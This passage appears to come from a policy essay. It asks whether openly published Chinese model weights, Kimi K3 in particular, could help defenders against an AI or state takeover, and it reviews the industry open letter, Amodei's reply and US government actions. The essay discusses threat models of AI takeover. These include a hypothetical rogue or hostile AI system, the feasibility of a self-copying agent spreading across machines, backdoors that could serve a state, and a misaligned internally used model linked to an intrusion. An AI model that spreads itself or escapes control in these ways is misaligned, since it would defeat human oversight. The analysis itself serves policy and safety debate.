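Running K3 at the scale needed to contest a leading system would take far more chips. Suppose each group of 32 chips could keep 50 agents working at once. The 200,000 defending copies in the earlier example would then need 4,000 groups, or 128,000 chips, and would cost about $43 million a week. Several governments together could pay that. Diverting the chips from their usual work would be harder, so the third claim holds for K3 only if someone has arranged this beforehand.

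### Defence, misuse and escaped copies

Hugging Face published its account of the July break-in on the day Moonshot announced K3, so K3 came too late for that investigation. It would probably have suited the work, because it is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the model the staff used. It also does not refuse attack commands, which helps investigators as much as it helps criminals.

Businesses use Kimi models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions that the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi and that the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of it. These examples show that American companies will adopt Chinese weights when it suits them, but neither involves defence, and the fourth claim depends on people using those weights to resist a takeover.

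It also needs copies without the leader's faults. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that an unnamed White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at other things. If K3 was distilled from American models, it may have picked up visible habits from them. Hidden traits are less of a worry, since they seem to pass only between models that share a base.

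K3 is probably still a more independent check on an American system than a copy of that system would be. It would be a poor choice against a takeover by the Chinese state, because a backdoor in K3 could serve that state. Defenders would benefit from keeping models from more than one country, whichever takeover they fear.

The fifth claim is the hardest to settle. K3's hacking ability and weak safeguards make some misuse likely, but its extent is unknown. The government assessment covered only hacking, not the risk of biological weapons, which could outweigh every other consideration.

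K3 is poorly suited to an agent that spreads by copying itself. Its files would take about three and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, compared with 16 minutes for Qwen3.5-122B. Few poorly protected machines have the eight newest-generation chips needed to run it.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Four days after the announcement, Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) described a renewed effort in Washington to ban Chinese models and warned that a ban on files anyone can download might be nearly impossible to enforce. On 24 July, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and many smaller companies responded by signing an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign. The letter does not mention Kimi or China.

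The signatories write mostly about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. They also make two arguments about safety. First, outsiders may be unable to detect when a closed model fails, and relying on a few such models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Second, defenders need comparably capable models when attackers use advanced AI. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They ask the government to widen access to computing power and to invest in shared data and testing tools.

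Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out servers or build products on other companies' models, so they gain when capable models are free.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He, too, opposes a ban, because criminals would keep using the models anyway and are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes three other measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling. It should also act against large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Finally, every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment dangers before release. Amodei thinks this testing would have to be global, and that China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten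 China as well.

Amodei also doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, with biology as the main example, and wants tests to decide the question.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with K3, and limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei, however, denies that the aim is to protect Anthropic's business.

Neither text directly addresses takeover by one AI system, but several of their claims bear on it. The letter's warning about single points of failure comes closest to the case for publishing weights as a hedge. If one company's system turned hostile, people with other models would not depend on it. But the signatories are mostly thinking of a failed supplier that customers can replace with another of similar quality, which is a different problem from an attacker far stronger than every alternative. Their demand for comparable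 capability is sound in principle, but K3 did not meet it in hacking.

Amodei most fears a takeover by a state. An authoritarian government might use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or repress its own people. According to the statement, whether the state's companies publish weights is irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that they train in secret and give to the army. This is a strong objection to the hedge's second claim.

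The proposed limits on chips and distillation would make it harder for China to get ahead, but they would also leave Chinese open models further behind the American leaders. Most people outside the leading companies would rely on those open models against an American system. The proposed testing before release would help people find misaligned models, but it could miss a model that its developer never meant to release, such as the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. To protect against takeover, the testing rule would have to cover models in internal use.

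### What governments have decided since

The American government has not banned K3 or any other Chinese open-weight model. In June, before K3's release, President Trump signed an order giving the government access to certain models up to 30 days before they are released. On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies how it would test these models. The plan is voluntary and covers closed American models with leading hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It exempts American open-weight models, though the government may review them later if their abilities increase sharply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

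This differs considerably from Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike. To guard against takeover, it makes sense to test the leading closed models first, but a company that can decline a test can do so when it has something to hide. Exempting open models is harder to defend, because nobody can undo their release.

Other decisions have concerned dependence on China and the copying of American technology. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies later in August. In November, officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which might discourage companies from using them without a ban. AsiaOne reports that the government had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. On 20 November, a report from the House Homeland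 Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Its main recommendations include building an American alternative.

Companies have acted faster than the government on distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October, which it said had cut the amount of reasoning text copiers could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. If other American companies do the same, later Chinese models may fall further behind. That could weaken open weights as a hedge more than any government decision so far.

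China's policy supports open models abroad while regulating AI services at home. Commey cites the chair's statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference, which endorsed responsible international open-source ecosystems. China's rules for domestic services give it no power to recall copies held in other countries. American chip controls are similarly limited, since they can slow the training of later models but cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a finished one.

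Congress is considering stricter rules for the government's own use of Chinese models. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from using these models and software built on them, with exceptions for national security and security research. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models from Moonshot and nine other Chinese developers, or models derived from them by fine-tuning or distillation. Neither bill had become law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and a Senate committee had by then passed separate versions of the defence bill.

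There is good reason to keep K3 out of military systems, where a hidden backdoor could be disastrous. But the Pentagon has more computing power and authority than almost anyone else who might resist a rogue American system, and the Senate's draft would require it to use American or allied models to do so. If the Pentagon could not trust the models hosted by the leading companies, it would need open ones such as Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the best closed models when it came out.
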